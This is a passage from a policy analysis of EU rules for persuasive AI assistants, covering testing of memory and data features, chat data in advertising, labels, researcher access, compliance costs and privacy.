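A company can make an assistant more persuasive without changing its model, for instance by giving it a longer memory or access to bank accounts. If a trial showed that such features had a large effect, each major addition should require a new test.

The Code partly provides for this. Developers must update their report if they have good reason to think it no longer justifies treating the risk as acceptable. Samwald and colleagues give changes in "use and/or integrations into AI systems" as an example. But the developer is the first to judge whether a change matters, and a developer that has never tested memory has little basis for deciding.

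The deadline is also ambiguous. When a deliberate change to a model makes an update necessary, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For other updates, it only has to finish within a reasonable time. A company could release a bank connection before testing it, arguing that the connection changes the product and not the model. A regulator could reply that the connection gives the model a new tool, which counts elsewhere in the Code as a change to what the model can do.

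A clearer rule would require a test before release for any of these changes:

- access to a new kind of personal data, such as bank transactions, health records or private messages
- a much longer memory, or one that carries information between different parts of someone's life
- a switch from asking people to turn on memory to turning it on by default
- permission for advertisers or other sponsors to influence the assistant's replies.

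Some changes don't need a large human trial. Companies add data connections so often that if each one had its own trial, the trials would soon overlap. With the staged testing described earlier, companies could reserve human trials for new kinds of sensitive data. For example, a company that had already tested one bank connection wouldn't need a full trial for the next bank.

Memory is harder to test before release because it builds up over months. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, which isn't enough to measure the effects of a year of conversations. Companies would need to run long trials with volunteers after release, and have a plan for limiting the feature if the trials showed a problem.

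### Chat data in adverts and politics

Facebook uses AI chats to choose adverts. Testing only the chatbot would miss any effect on those adverts, so evaluators also need to test adverts chosen with and without chat data.

According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), EU law already bars online platforms from showing people adverts based on profiling with sensitive data, even if privacy law would otherwise let them process that data. But EU law defines online platforms as services that spread users' content to the public, so the ban may not cover adverts inside a private chat.

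The legal category of sensitive data also leaves out income and debts, though it includes health, religion and political opinions. The law would therefore protect details of Ruth's son's asthma more than details of her overdue rent, although the rent might be much more useful to someone selling her a loan. If trials found that financial data made chatbots especially persuasive, that would be a good reason to restrict its use for selling.

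A simple rule would let an assistant use what people tell it when helping them, but require separate consent before it uses that information to sell them things or influence their vote. The assistant could use Ruth's arrears to help her plan a budget, but would need her separate consent to use them to choose a loan advert. The two uses would sometimes be hard to distinguish, because recommending a cheaper loan might be both good advice and a sale. Regulators could start with clear cases, where somebody is paying for the recommendation.

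Rules about paid promotion and chatbots' instructions may also reduce persuasion more than rules about personal data. In the shopping experiment, the largest difference between chatbots came from telling one to persuade people, not from giving it their personal data. A company can follow every rule on personal data and still have its assistant promote what advertisers pay for.

### Warnings and labels

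EU law requires political adverts to carry labels, and campaigns must disclose any use of AI to target them. Labels show people who is trying to persuade them, but may not make the persuasion much weaker. In the shopping experiment, an upfront warning and "Sponsored" labels had no statistically significant effect on how many people chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues also found that people identified the promoted books with an average accuracy of only 35% when those books were labelled.

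Given the margins of error in that experiment, the warning and labels could have cut the share by as much as 12 percentage points or had no effect. At the EDPB's event on political targeting, one speaker cited internal research suggesting that transparency alone doesn't undo the effects of microtargeting. This fits the earlier experiment in which pop-up warnings didn't remove the advantage of tailored adverts.

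Disclosure is still worthwhile because people have a right to know who is behind a message, and it helps journalists and regulators investigate. But companies shouldn't claim that a label makes a chatbot safer unless a trial shows it does. They could also test the timing of warnings. A notice that appears just as the assistant recommends a sponsored loan might work better than one at the start of the chat.

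### Access for outside researchers

Outside researchers can test a fixed message as soon as they have a copy. To test a chatbot, they need to use it, and to measure the effect of its memory, they must be able to turn memory on and off at random. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing these systems is difficult without access to their goals, restrictions and records.

The Code requires developers to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days. This strongly protects outside research, but it covers the models, not necessarily the products built around them. Researchers might get a version without the memory, connected accounts or advertising instructions in the product people use.

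Testing persuasion properly would require access to the complete product. Researchers could create accounts with invented histories to check what the assistant says, and recruit volunteers to measure its effects, so they wouldn't need to read other users' conversations. The company should also give them the product's instructions, because otherwise they can't tell whether a persuasive reply came from the model itself or was requested by an advertiser.

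### Cost and lawful speech

A company with a popular assistant could afford the estimated £150,000 for a large four-group trial, but many small companies could not. The Code allows simpler procedures for smaller companies and encourages developers to share testing methods. Several companies could jointly fund one large trial of a common feature, such as memory, and then run smaller checks on their own products.

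The cost of complying with rules on political adverts can also reduce lawful speech. An opinion article in Euronews (2025) reports that Meta and Google decided to stop carrying political adverts in response to the EU's rules, a change that also affects think tanks and charities. People at the EDPB's event warned that some countries now had very little online political advertising, and that voters might hear less about local elections and initiatives.

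Chatbot rules could likewise lead an honest campaign to close a chatbot that answers voters' questions, while a foreign influence operation would carry on. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* argues for keeping chatbots' voting advice available while reducing the risks from advertising, errors and bias. Requirements to name the sponsor and keep a record of the chatbot's instructions would cost much less to meet than a trial before every campaign.

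A limit based only on persuasive effect would also stop some helpful uses of AI. A five-point limit, for example, would have banned the cancer-screening chatbot that Sehgal and colleagues tested. A large effect should therefore lead to closer checks on accuracy, manipulative techniques and whose interests the system serves, rather than to an automatic ban. The same applies to personalisation, which can make good advice easier to understand.

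### Privacy as a reason in itself

People may not want a campaign to know their political views even if the information doesn't help it persuade them. European law already reflects this. *Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left broke GDPR with Facebook targeting* (Rijo, 2026) reports decisions from September 2026 that four German parties broke data protection law with 2021 adverts aimed at voters' political interests. The violation was the use of the data, so regulators didn't need to show that the adverts had changed anyone's vote.

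Lawmakers therefore don't have to wait for persuasion trials before limiting the use of intimate data. A finding that the data adds little to persuasion could even strengthen the case for privacy, because EU law generally lets organisations use only the personal data they need. A campaign would struggle to justify using thousands of profiles to gain half a point.

Privacy rules still can't replace tests of persuasion. Many people let an assistant remember them because that makes it more useful. Their consent can make the data use lawful, but they can give it without knowing whether the data will make it easier for the assistant to sell them a loan. A chatbot with no stored data can also be highly persuasive, and privacy law does little to address that.
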